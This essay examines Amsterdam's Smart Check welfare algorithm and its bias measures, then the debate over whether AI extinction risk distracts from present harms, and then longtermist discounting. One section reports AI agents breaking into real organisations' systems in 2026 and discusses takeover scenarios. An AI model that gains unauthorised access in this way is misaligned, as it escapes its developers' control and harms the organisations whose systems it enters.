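The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first decision, whether an application needs investigating. The model estimated how likely an application was to contain serious errors, including honest mistakes, rather than how likely it was to be fraudulent.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in a public list of government algorithms (the Algorithm Register), the model scored each application using 15 pieces of information about matters such as the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. If the score was above 0.56, an enforcement employee checked whether the case needed investigating. A second employee then investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. So nobody could lose a benefit because of the score alone, but a high score could lead to an intrusive investigation and a late payment.

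The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because these can reveal a person's ethnic background. They also chose a model that lets staff see how each piece of information affects the score.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had misjudged one ethnic group more often, the model could repeat their mistakes. The past cases also differed from ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than 50% of them were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

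The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. It had projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. If the projection had been right, the system would have paid for itself in about three months.

### What the Participation Council was asked

Dutch law requires cities to involve welfare recipients in decisions about how they run the welfare system. Amsterdam did this through its Participation Council. Under the city's ordinance, *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the council had up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for recipients, and the rest went to organisations that represent them, including trade unions.

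The Council could advise the city's executive (the mayor and aldermen) whether or not it was asked. The executive had to weigh the advice "expressly", but the Council had no veto. Its role was consultative, though it had a firmer legal basis than the public votes AI companies have organised. The ordinance also made the executive responsible for ensuring that recipients did not suffer for serving on the Council, a sensible protection for people whose income depends on the department they criticise.

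City staff first presented their plan in the autumn of 2021. They explained the model's purpose, its data and the bias analysis, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, and asked for formal advice. Two more meetings did not convince the members. In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It gave three main reasons:

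- Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data in this way was disproportionate.
- Using year of birth and some other characteristics as signs of risk was discriminatory.
- The city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

The developers acted on the second point. They removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and cut the number of variables overall. They continued with the project, and the Council stopped taking part.

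### Whether to do it and how to do it fairly

The Council mainly objected to looking for errors in this way at all, while officials worked on how to do it without treating some groups worse than others. A better model could achieve that and still leave the Council's objection unresolved.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the Council would never have approved because there was "too much emotion in that group". But the Council's point about proportionality rests on arithmetic. If 3% of 1,600 applications are fraudulent, the city would score more than 1,500 honest people to find 48 fraudulent applications.

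The argument has a weakness, because caseworkers were already screening every application and would have continued without Smart Check. The city was also looking for serious errors of any kind, and an honest applicant who makes one can end up in debt when the city reclaims the money. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Council, didn't defend the caseworkers' screening. When the journalists asked her about discrimination by caseworkers, she replied that the Council had always said it existed.

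Outside experts also disagreed about the first question. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, accepts profiling welfare recipients under strict conditions and without using characteristics such as gender. Amnesty International thinks governments should not use AI for such decisions at all. Many recipients may agree with Amnesty. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. Better safeguards might therefore not have persuaded the Council.

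Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and recipients' duty to document every change in their lives. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. That system's mistakes would do much less damage, since someone might only get an unnecessary letter. Smart Check dealt with people who might receive too much or be wrongly investigated, but not with people who received nothing because they had never applied.

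### Four measures of wrongful suspicion

Officials first had to decide what a fair distribution of mistakes would be. Lighthouse Reports compared four common measures of fairness, using results from the city's first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
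| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests that it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The city chose the second measure because it wanted each group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. It thought the last measure reflected efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible, but an example with invented numbers shows what it leaves out.

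| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with serious errors | 100 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 38% | 24% |

This model is fair by the city's measure because it wrongly flags 5% of each group. But investigators will find nothing wrong in 38% of the flagged files from group A, compared with 24% from group B. Flagged people in group A could reasonably complain that the city investigates their group on weaker grounds.

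The city could fix this by wrongly flagging only 25 people in group A. About 24% of the flags in each group would then be wrong, but members of group B would be twice as likely to face a needless investigation (5% against 2.5%). Unless the model is perfect, both measures can be equal only if it finds a smaller share of the errors in group B than in group A. If it caught just 80 of group B's 200 errors, the groups would match on both measures, but the model would miss 60% of the errors in group B and only 20% in group A.

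The conflict arises because the two groups make serious errors at different rates. In the city's data, the figures for the first model imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants needed investigating. City staff had judged who needed investigating, so the difference could partly reflect bias.

### How the bias changed direction

In May 2022, two months after the Council's letter, the city's analysts ran the first model on recent applications. Staff then reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

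The city also measured the mistakes of its own caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the team changed the weight of each past case in the training data. They gave cases with serious errors less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for cases without such errors. The model therefore learned as if non-Western applicants had made fewer serious errors than the records showed.

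After this, Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, as were Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the team had corrected only for nationality. The bias against men remained, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially, the same kind of conflict as in the example. De Zwart warned that the model might still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that such bias would be hard to detect.

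The city tried the corrected model on live applications in mid-2023. Elected councillors had first heard about the project that March, when it was already several years old and more than a year after welfare recipients had seen the plan. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the council was "being informed".

In the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Lighthouse Reports found that applicants with children were also at a disadvantage, a bias the city had not checked for.

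The model also led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was probably too low, because more than half the applications in the model's training data needed investigating. Raising the cut-off would have been easy, but the change in the model's bias is harder to explain.

Some of the 22% gap between women and men could be due to chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 160 of the 1,600 applicants, and equal numbers of men and women had applied, the gap would mean that 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the model treated both sexes the same. This may help explain why the city's evaluation called the bias analysis inconclusive.

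The accounts also differ on whether the pilot worked. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and made fewer wrongful flags. The journalists found that it was no better at picking out cases that needed investigating. Their account deserves more weight because they analysed results from the pilot, although the city had to run the calculations for them in order to protect applicants' privacy. But during the pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

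### Why the city ended the pilot

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 because he could not be certain that the model did not discriminate, and the city had made that certainty a condition for continuing. He later told councillors that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city council agreed with his decision in April 2024.

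The Participation Council had asked for the same outcome 20 months earlier. The city went ahead anyway, though the Council's advice did change the model's inputs. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that city councillors' concerns reflected those of the Participation Council, but this overlap doesn't show that one caused the other. In early November, De Zwart had also urged the city to stop, and Dutch politicians remembered the childcare scandal. These warnings probably made a biased result more damaging for the alderman, but he gave the result itself as his reason.

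If the pilot had shown equal error rates, the city would no longer have had that reason not to introduce the system. It could have introduced it even though the Council's objection about proportionality would have been just as strong.

On 24 January 2024 the city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) cites as the reason an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The executive had proposed the abolition about two weeks after the pilot ended, but the decision does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a link. The abolition left recipients without a formal council of their own when councillors confirmed the end of Smart Check in April, although the city planned to consult organisations that represent them in the meantime.

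A new advisory council followed a year later. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), it gets more practical support from the city but can still only advise. The executive chose its first members and appoints its chair. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes everyone who learned how to question an algorithm while on the old council.

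### Back to the caseworkers

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to human screening, which it had tested and found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

City councillors asked how the welfare department prevents such bias. A draft reply from 2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, lists written instructions, optional training and a second employee who checks every decision. That employee can notice a mistake in a single file, but can't tell from it that the department wrongly investigates women more often than men. The Smart Check team found that pattern by comparing many cases, but the draft mentions the team's work only in a note about possibly adding a reference.

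Complaints are unlikely to reveal the pattern either, because someone who faces a needless investigation, like a rejected job applicant, sees only their own case. Between 2021 and 2023, the department received 301 complaints about how staff treated people. Since 2020, only four complaints have had the word "discrimination" in their subject description.

The EU's duties for high-risk systems will apply to software for welfare decisions from December 2027, but they do not cover caseworkers who decide without AI. The Council's objection protected recipients from the model's mistakes only after the pilot had failed, and it did not protect them from the mistakes caseworkers were already making.

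### A lawsuit against the French system

In 2025, French campaigners were taking the national welfare authority to court, trying to use a power that the Participation Council lacked. They claim the authority's algorithm discriminates against people with low incomes and people with disabilities. The authority had told Lighthouse Reports that it had never checked its model for bias.

An agency can ignore advice, but it has to obey a court order. A lawsuit can also challenge whether the state may use a system at all, the question that Amsterdam's officials set aside. However, the French case was still under way in June 2025, so it had not yet shown that affected people could stop such a system. Litigation is also slow, and the French algorithm was already in use, while Amsterdam's recipients could object before the city had scored any live applications.

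When one welfare recipient wins in court, the system does not necessarily change for others. In 1984 a Dutch welfare office cut off benefits to Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, after a neighbour who worked there had secretly recorded visits by a male friend. She sued and won, but Dutch investigators kept broad powers to look into recipients' private lives, and Amsterdam continued to visit every applicant's home until 2007.

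## Whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms

The Dutch parents whom the authorities wrongly accused of fraud could show how an algorithm had harmed them. Some critics argue that people like them get less help because researchers, companies and ministers spend so much time on the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Philosophers call this an existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defines it as the potential for outcomes that would make humanity extinct or cause a decline from which its potential to thrive could never recover. If the critics are right, an institution that puts this risk first harms the people whose problems it ranks lower, even if it means well.

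### What could be crowded out

The claim is that present harms get less public attention, research effort, money or legislation than they would if nobody worried about extinction. A finding about one of these four doesn't settle the others. Newspapers could fill with stories about extinction while research on discrimination grows, and a legislature could drop provisions on bias from a bill while voters remain worried about it.

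Growth in work on extinction doesn't by itself prove that it crowds out work on present harms either. A donor who pays for work on extinction might otherwise have paid for malaria nets, in which case no money was diverted from people harmed by AI.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, are among the best-known critics of the focus on future existential threats. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, cite them for the argument that this focus obscures the harm AI systems already do. Gebru and Torres also trace many of the AI safety movement's ideas back to eugenics, as Silva and Serena Oduro recount in their study of safety research and race. Even if that history is entirely accurate, it does not show where money and attention go today.

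In 2023 the editors of *Nature* joined the critics with an appeal, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues separately that extinction deserves little attention because the evidence for it is missing, while job losses, bias and concentrated computing power are already visible. The two arguments are independent, because the probability of extinction doesn't determine how much concern about it diverts attention from present harms.

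People who put extinction first often defend that ranking without addressing whether it crowds out work on present harms. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's models, called the prospect of machines replacing humans a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Neither man denied in these remarks that the ranking leaves anyone worse off, and a funder who agreed with Tegmark would have a reason to move money from present harms to extinction risk.

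Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly deny that concern about extinction crowds out present harms. They tested the claim on members of the public. In the university's announcement of their results, Gilardi says the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain. The third, in June, had another 4,800 Americans. The British government dropped bias from its AI institute's remit in February 2025, after all three experiments had been run.

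Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias, or the benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

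People who read the extinction headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If worry about extinction displaced worry about present harms, they should also have rated those harms lower.

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
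| Can AI cause them? | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Can AI cause them? | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| How likely are they? | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| How likely are they? | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| How large is their impact? | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| How large is their impact? | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Six of the seven effects are positive, which is the opposite of what the critics predict. The exception, which is the largest effect in the table, disappeared in the third experiment. That experiment was bigger and asked every participant about all the outcomes instead of one from each category, so the earlier effect was probably due to chance, though one failed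 replication doesn't rule out a small effect.

In all four groups of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They expected both kinds of harm to have about equally large impacts, which is surprising if existential harm means human extinction. Perhaps many participants didn't picture extinction when they read the statements.

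These are good experiments on a narrow question. Reading five headlines once is very different from reading such stories every week for three years. Participants could also rate every danger highly because they didn't have to choose between them, whereas a minister with one budget has to take from one programme to give to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it doesn't settle whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. That gap could exist in a ministry even if every voter worried about bias.

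### Research on ethics grew too

Research effort is easier to count than attention. Silva and Oduro had a language model sort the papers from ten AI conferences. They defined safety as work on controlling, understanding and securing highly capable systems, and ethics as work on harms to people and groups.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
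| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers that focus on race | 17 | 69 |
| Papers that name Black communities | 7 | 24 |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled and their share of all papers rose. Work on race grew about as fast as ethics work as a whole. The share of papers on other topics, such as improving model performance in general, fell.

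Ethics researchers also kept publishing at technical conferences, not only at their own. In 2025 the seven technical conferences accepted 836 ethics papers, more than twice as many as all ten conferences had accepted in 2020.

Research on AI ethics might still have grown faster without the boom in safety research. A student who started a doctorate on model safety in 2023 might otherwise have studied discrimination, and counts of published papers can't show this. The counts do rule out the simplest version of the claim, that research on present harms declines as safety research grows.

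They also measure safety research, which is not the same as concern about extinction. Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, deal mainly with biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception by models or ways to control them. The true number is higher because the study left out preprints and blog posts, where safety researchers publish much of their newest work. Even so, most of the growth at these conferences was in technical work that could also help someone find out why a model rejects older job applicants.

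### Why no safety paper named Black communities

None of the 2,182 safety papers in the study named Black or African-diaspora communities in its abstract, and this is likely to be the study's most quoted result.

Much of that follows from the sorting rules, which classified even work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. A paper showing that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in African American English would normally count as ethics, even though it names Black speakers. Silva and Oduro chose this narrow definition of safety because AI companies use it in their safety frameworks, and they acknowledge that the separation of race from safety is "partly true by construction".

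*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) had classified many of the same papers using a broader definition of safety. Silva and Oduro could match 1,882 of the papers it classified as safety. Under their own rules, they classified 27% of these as safety and almost 10%, about 180 papers, as ethics. Some of those 180 may well name Black communities. If so, the broader definition would raise the count from zero to a small number.

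Silva and Oduro tried to avoid the problem by examining vocabulary. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the racial harm in safety terms, regardless of the paper's class. But they treated words such as "bias" and "fairness" as ethics vocabulary, and it is hard to write about racial discrimination without them.

Using a language model to label the papers seems to have caused few errors. A second model from another developer agreed almost perfectly with the first on which papers name Black communities. One of the researchers checked the 12 disagreements and found that the first model had wrongly missed four papers. Some abstracts, for example, referred to "dark-skinned patients" without naming a community. A more important limitation is that the models saw only titles and abstracts. If a safety paper mentions its tests for racist answers only in its fifth section, the study counts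 it as not mentioning race.

One difference that depends less on definitions is that about 1% of safety papers use data from human participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers. This matters because researchers cannot learn whom a model harms by testing only the model.

Safety measures sometimes cause harm themselves. Several papers in the sample found that filters for toxic language and hate speech, and training meant to make models behave well, disadvantage racial minorities, especially people who write in African American English. A tool built to protect users in general makes the service worse for some of them, even without any competition for attention or money. The papers described this as an ethics problem, and the engineers who build the next filter may never read the paper that explains why it happens.

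### Two groups that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They took 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and mapped the co-authorship links among everyone who had written at least two. Of those links, 83.1% were within safety or within ethics.

That figure probably overstates the divide. Of the 4,564 authors, 2,328 (51%) had papers that matched keywords from both fields. The calculation seems either to omit these authors or to assign each of them to one group, because the separate percentages for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) yield exactly 83.1% if every link joins two authors from those groups.

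Another of their measures shows a smaller gap. Co-authorship links connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher within five steps in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% if labels were assigned at random. But two ethics researchers are even less likely to be connected this way, at 15.0%.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 papers on how seriously each engages with the other field and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. That description is too strong for many of these papers. A paper on the mathematics of neural networks, for example, may leave out discrimination because it has nothing to add on the subject.

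Only 32 papers, fewer than 1%, attacked the other field's whole approach to the problem, and most of those came from ethics. Another 59 seriously tried to combine the two approaches. The dispute is much less visible in the research literature than in newspaper interviews.

Separate fields can both grow, as these two did, so separation is not evidence of crowding out. Roytburg and Miller point out a different problem with separation, which is that each group gives policymakers an incomplete account of what could go wrong. A minister who consults only one group may not realise that anything is missing.

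### Money and law

Nobody appears to have published reliable yearly totals for spending on the two fields. Company budgets are mostly secret, and an interpretability researcher's salary could count towards either field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, though they think it may be one of the main causes of the hostility.

In August 2023, months after hundreds of scientists and executives had warned of extinction from AI, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. So the warnings did not immediately stop this kind of funding. But foundations decide on grants months in advance, and a handful of public awards from 2023 can't show what has happened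 since.

Warnings about extinction have not made AI companies well prepared to prevent it, either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven AI developers in summer 2025 for their plans against existential risk, and the highest was a D. The institute campaigns on these dangers and may grade strictly, but the companies would presumably have done better if they had moved money from work on bias to work on preventing extinction.

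In Britain, the extra funding for the AI Security Institute is far larger than the equality commission's budget. But that funding was new money. The government had already restricted the commission's budget for years before ministers began discussing extinction, and the commission stayed underfunded for the same reasons as before.

Law gives the critics better evidence. The European Code kept biological weapons and loss of control on its compulsory list of risks but moved discrimination off it. However, the first two drafts included all three, and neither the Code's drafters nor the Colorado legislators who dropped the duty to prevent discrimination gave concern about extinction as the reason.

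Crowding out could also work indirectly. Hoes and Gilardi note a common complaint that talk of existential risk suits technology companies. A government that wants to be seen to act on AI will find catastrophe laws easier to pass than laws on biased decisions, because catastrophe laws bind so few companies. Present harms would then lose out mainly because preventing them imposes costs on more businesses. Concern about extinction would still contribute by letting the government show it had acted on AI without addressing those harms. The American state laws fit this explanation, though they don't prove it.

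### Catastrophe by accumulation

The dispute depends on treating existential risks and present harms as different things. Kasirzadeh questions this distinction by describing two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

In what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is one abrupt event. The usual example is a superintelligent system that pursues a badly chosen goal and removes the people in its way. The philosopher Toby Ord includes this idea in his definition, saying that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

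In the accumulative hypothesis, no single event is large enough. The process has three stages:

1. AI causes many smaller disruptions, such as fake news reports, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, discrimination and lost jobs.
2. These interact and weaken the institutions that would normally limit the damage. People who no longer trust the news or the courts, for example, are harder to organise in an emergency.
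3. A moderate shock, which a healthier society would have survived, sets off failures that spread from one system to the next until recovery is impossible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society can absorb any shock below 100, and each year of unrepaired damage lowers this limit by 5. A shock of 60 does no lasting harm in the first year. After nine years the limit is 55, and the same shock causes a collapse. An analyst who looked only at the final shock would miss most of the cause.

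On this view, reducing present harms also reduces existential risk, so the two groups of researchers have a reason to work together. The view would also change the ministry's choice in the earlier worked example. In assessing the faulty benefits system, the ministry would count the loss of trust in government as well as the money that 200,000 households lose.

It is hard to say how much any particular harm contributes to collapse. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to later work, and without them an analyst could claim that almost anything brings collapse closer. Societies also repair themselves: the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal and Amsterdam later cancelled its own model, so some of the damage led to correction instead of accumulating. The argument could also serve present victims badly. The families have a claim whether or not civilisation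 is at stake, but if wrongful refusals are treated as important because they might help to end civilisation, a ministry that decides they won't can go back to ignoring them.

Grey and Segerie join the concerns more simply by placing every risk on one scale. Harms to individuals and local communities, such as biased hiring, are at the bottom. Catastrophic risks, which in their scheme affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, come next, followed by existential risks. The scale includes gradual dangers, such as the concentration of power and people's growing dependence on AI, which shows how one kind of harm can grow into another. But biased hiring is still at the bottom, and Grey and Segerie report that some researchers would give priority to preventing irreversible disasters even when these are unlikely. The scale also doesn't show how to divide a budget between the two concerns.

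Some more practical proposals are for shared work. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats groups fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study systematically how safeguards interfere with one another and who is harmed when they do. The toxicity filters that penalise African American English would be an obvious first case to study.

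### After AI agents broke into real organisations

Critics usually treat loss of control as speculative. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (December 2025) asserted that none of the developments needed for an AI takeover had happened. It called for a low estimate of the danger until there was concrete evidence of the necessary capabilities and failures. Other critics had argued that such fears assume a competence that real systems often lack.

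In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without instructions at each step) broke into the computers of real organisations. One of them, an unreleased OpenAI model, broke into Hugging Face.

A break-in at a named company is a present harm. It is also a small example of what people call loss of control, because an AI system did something its developer had failed to prevent. People who think institutions should deal with documented harms first should therefore include it.

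The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. They show that agents can get into systems without authorization, but not that such agents would resist being shut down, improve themselves without limit or pursue goals that conflict with human survival. A critic can reasonably treat the break-ins as a serious security problem and still think a takeover very unlikely. The disagreement is about whether these small failures of control are part of the same process that could lead to a takeover. If they are, each break-in is a warning, and work on preventing the next one protects people now as well as later. If a takeover would require completely different abilities, fixing today's agents may do little to prevent it.

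Timing is no longer a good reason to rank loss of control above or below discrimination. The White House Accord covers unintended break-ins but not biased decisions, although both are already happening. A more likely explanation for the difference is that a company hit by a break-in can raise the alarm, while few people rejected by biased software can.

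## How institutions weigh people not yet born

People rejected by biased software can at least complain to a regulator or look for a lawyer, but someone who will be born in 2100 can't do either, or vote or answer a survey. Institutions count such people in two main ways. Economists put a value on future losses and reduce it by a percentage for each year until the loss occurs, and some governments appoint a person to speak for later generations.

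### What a loss in 100 years counts for today

Discounting turns a future loss into a present value:

present value = loss ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the loss. One reason for discounting is that invested money grows, so a smaller sum now could cover a larger loss later. Another is that future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. Neither reason applies as easily to deaths, but the last column shows the result of discounting deaths at the same rate.

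| Discount rate | Present value of a 100 billion dollar loss in 100 years | Deaths in 100 years that count as much as one today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.8 billion dollars | 7 |
| 3% | 5.2 billion dollars | 19 |
| 7% | 115 million dollars | 868 |

Suppose an AI safety rule costs 1 billion dollars today and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing that loss. Its expected benefit is 1.38 billion dollars at a 2% discount rate but 520 million at 3%, so raising the rate by one percentage point makes the rule no longer worth its cost.

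American agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on regulatory analysis. The 2003 version used 3% for effects on consumption and 7% for effects on investment, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. A revision in November 2023 lowered the main rate to 2%. The revision also replaced the 7% rate with a separate method for valuing effects on capital, according to the journal article *Circular A-4* (2025).

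OMB (2023) got its 2% rate by averaging the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds over 30 years, which came to 1.7%, and adding 0.3 percentage points to switch to another measure of inflation. The rate stays at 2% until 2079, then falls in steps to 1.1% by 2164. On that schedule, a $100 billion loss in 2123 counts as about $15.2 billion in 2023.

The rates fall because nobody knows what future interest rates will be. Suppose the right rate for the next 100 years is either 1% or 3%, with equal probability. The $100 billion loss is then worth either $37 billion or $5.2 billion today, and the average is $21 billion. A single rate of about 1.6% gives the same result. That is below the 2% average of the two rates because the loss is so small at 3% that most of the average value comes from the 1% case. OMB did this calculation with 100,000 simulated paths.

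The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, told OMB that the discount rate is an ethical choice that depends on the analyst's preferences and ideology. That is largely right, because bond yields show how people alive now trade money today for money later, but not what someone born in 2100 would consider fair.

On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revised Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*). OMB did so in February. The revision had taken effect for newly proposed rules on 1 March 2024 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*), so its lower discount rate lasted less than a year.

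The same order may matter more to future people than the discount rate does. It requires agencies to name ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it required the total cost of the new rules they completed in the 2025 budget year, minus savings from repeals, to be well below zero. Because this cap doesn't count the harm that rules prevent, a cheap rule with enormous benefits in 2100 would need offsetting repeals at any discount rate, unless it fell under an exemption such as the one for national security.

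For AI disasters that might happen soon, the discount rate makes little difference. A loss of 100 billion dollars five years from now, the time frame of the survey of 272 experts, counts as 91 billion at 2% and 71 billion at 7%. Disagreement about the probability of such a disaster can matter far more.

But the discount rate matters a lot if the disaster would also prevent later generations from existing. If 100 million people are born every year forever, then at 2%, all those born from next year on count as much as 5 billion people today, which is fewer than are now alive. At 7%, they count as much as 1.4 billion.

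### The longtermist argument

Some philosophers think that result is badly wrong. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. They argue that this holds even if the far future starts only a hundred years from now, according to *Summary* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2022). The argument has four steps:

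1. A life matters equally whenever someone lives it. An analyst may discount money, but not a person's welfare just because it comes later.
2. The future could contain far more people than the present. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has over 200,000 years left. At 100 million births a year, that makes 20 trillion people.
3. Some choices made now have effects that last. Greaves and MacAskill focus on "persistent states", conditions that tend to continue once the world has entered them. Human extinction is the clearest case, and a dictatorship that nobody can remove might be another.
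4. A small change in the chance of entering such a state can therefore outweigh a large benefit now. If an action lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, it saves 20 million future lives in expectation.

Thornley's *Summary* separates the paper's claim about value from its claim about what people should do. Someone could accept every number above and still deny that people must always do whatever has the best results.

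The longtermist argument would change even rankings that already put catastrophe first. The experts' severity scale has a single top level for anything above a million deaths, including human extinction. On the longtermist view, extinction would be millions of times worse than a disaster that killed a million people, because humanity could never recover.

The fourth step multiplies a tiny probability by a vast number, so the result depends heavily on the exact probability. Suppose a research project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. With 20 trillion future people at stake, its expected value is 20,000 lives, more than the 10,000 that a clinic is certain to save. If the true chance is one in a trillion, the project's expected value is only 20 lives, far fewer than the clinic would save. A ministry could not determine from any evidence which of the two probabilities is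 right.

Longtermists can answer that many experts don't consider the danger from advanced AI tiny. But a funder has to know how much one grant or law would change the risk, and that change can be tiny and very uncertain even when the risk is large.

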